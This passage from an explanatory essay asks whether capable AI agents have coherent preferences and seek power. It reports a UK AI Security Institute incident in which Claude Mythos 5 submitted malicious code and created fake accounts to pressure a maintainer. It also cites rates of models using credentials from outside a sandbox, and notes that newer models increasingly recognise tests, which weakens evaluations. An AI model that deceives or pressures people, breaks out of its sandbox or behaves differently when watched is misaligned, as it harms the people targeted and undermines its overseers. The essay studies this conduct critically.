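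A model's behavior when it has a task to finish is more informative. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

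The institute then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects also broke rules they had endorsed, but those rules were about lotteries. Most people in Marta's position wouldn't blackmail the councillor, whereas the model treated a stranger in a comparable way.

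One incident can't show that capable agents in general seek power, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wanted power for its own sake. It used deception and pressure as means to an end, which is the behavior Bostrom's thesis concerns. The incident also shows that a system can act this way without consistent preferences, which is the point of the argument from human ambition. Byrnes expects a planner without social instincts to treat people as obstacles, and the attack fits that prediction. But a model that had learned from human writing to play a hacker might have done the same.

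Newer models have behaved better, attacking less often in the institute's replays. Anthropic also tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

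But the newer models also say more often that they may be in a test. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one of its evaluations. A model would attack less in tests if it had come to care about other people, but also if it had only become better at recognizing tests, so the improvement does not favour either explanation. Experimenters who study people can avoid this problem by running a dictator game in which even they cannot tell who made which choice, but it is much harder to hide a test from a model that looks for signs of one.

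### How much of the resemblance is copied?

People and language models both choose fairly consistently within one kind of problem and less consistently when the wording or setting changes. Both can still complete long projects. Unlike people, models have improved very quickly at long projects, and Mythos 5 was more ruthless than most people would be. The similarities may exist only because the models learned from human text.

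The ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues included a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text. It passed on 10 per cent of ladders, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for the finished model. Most of this gap may come from the scoring, so it is weak evidence that consistency comes mostly from later training. The researchers scored the unfinished model from its exact probabilities, which can dip by a tiny amount, but scored the others by counting choices. Once small dips were allowed for, the unfinished model's preferences followed the ladders about as closely as the others' did.

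Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about preserving life and species. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, some of a model's apparent inconsistency comes from disagreement among the millions of people who wrote that text, and a model trained on a single consistent author might be more consistent.

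Testing more models won't settle the question, because the models resemble each other. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models converge, probably because their training data overlap. In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of types of question was 0.79. The effective sample size of 20 models with that correlation is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.79), so they provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models. Such results are good evidence about language models, but they don't show much about what other capable agents would want.

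These preference tests also leave out the case that matters most to the maximizer model, in which an AI system far more capable than people can rewrite its own contradictory preferences. They examine systems such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which newer ones have since overtaken, and record the choices each system makes as its developers left it. None shows a system its own contradictions and gives it a way to remove them. Lichtenstein's student saw his contradiction and kept both answers, but nobody knows what a far more capable system would do.
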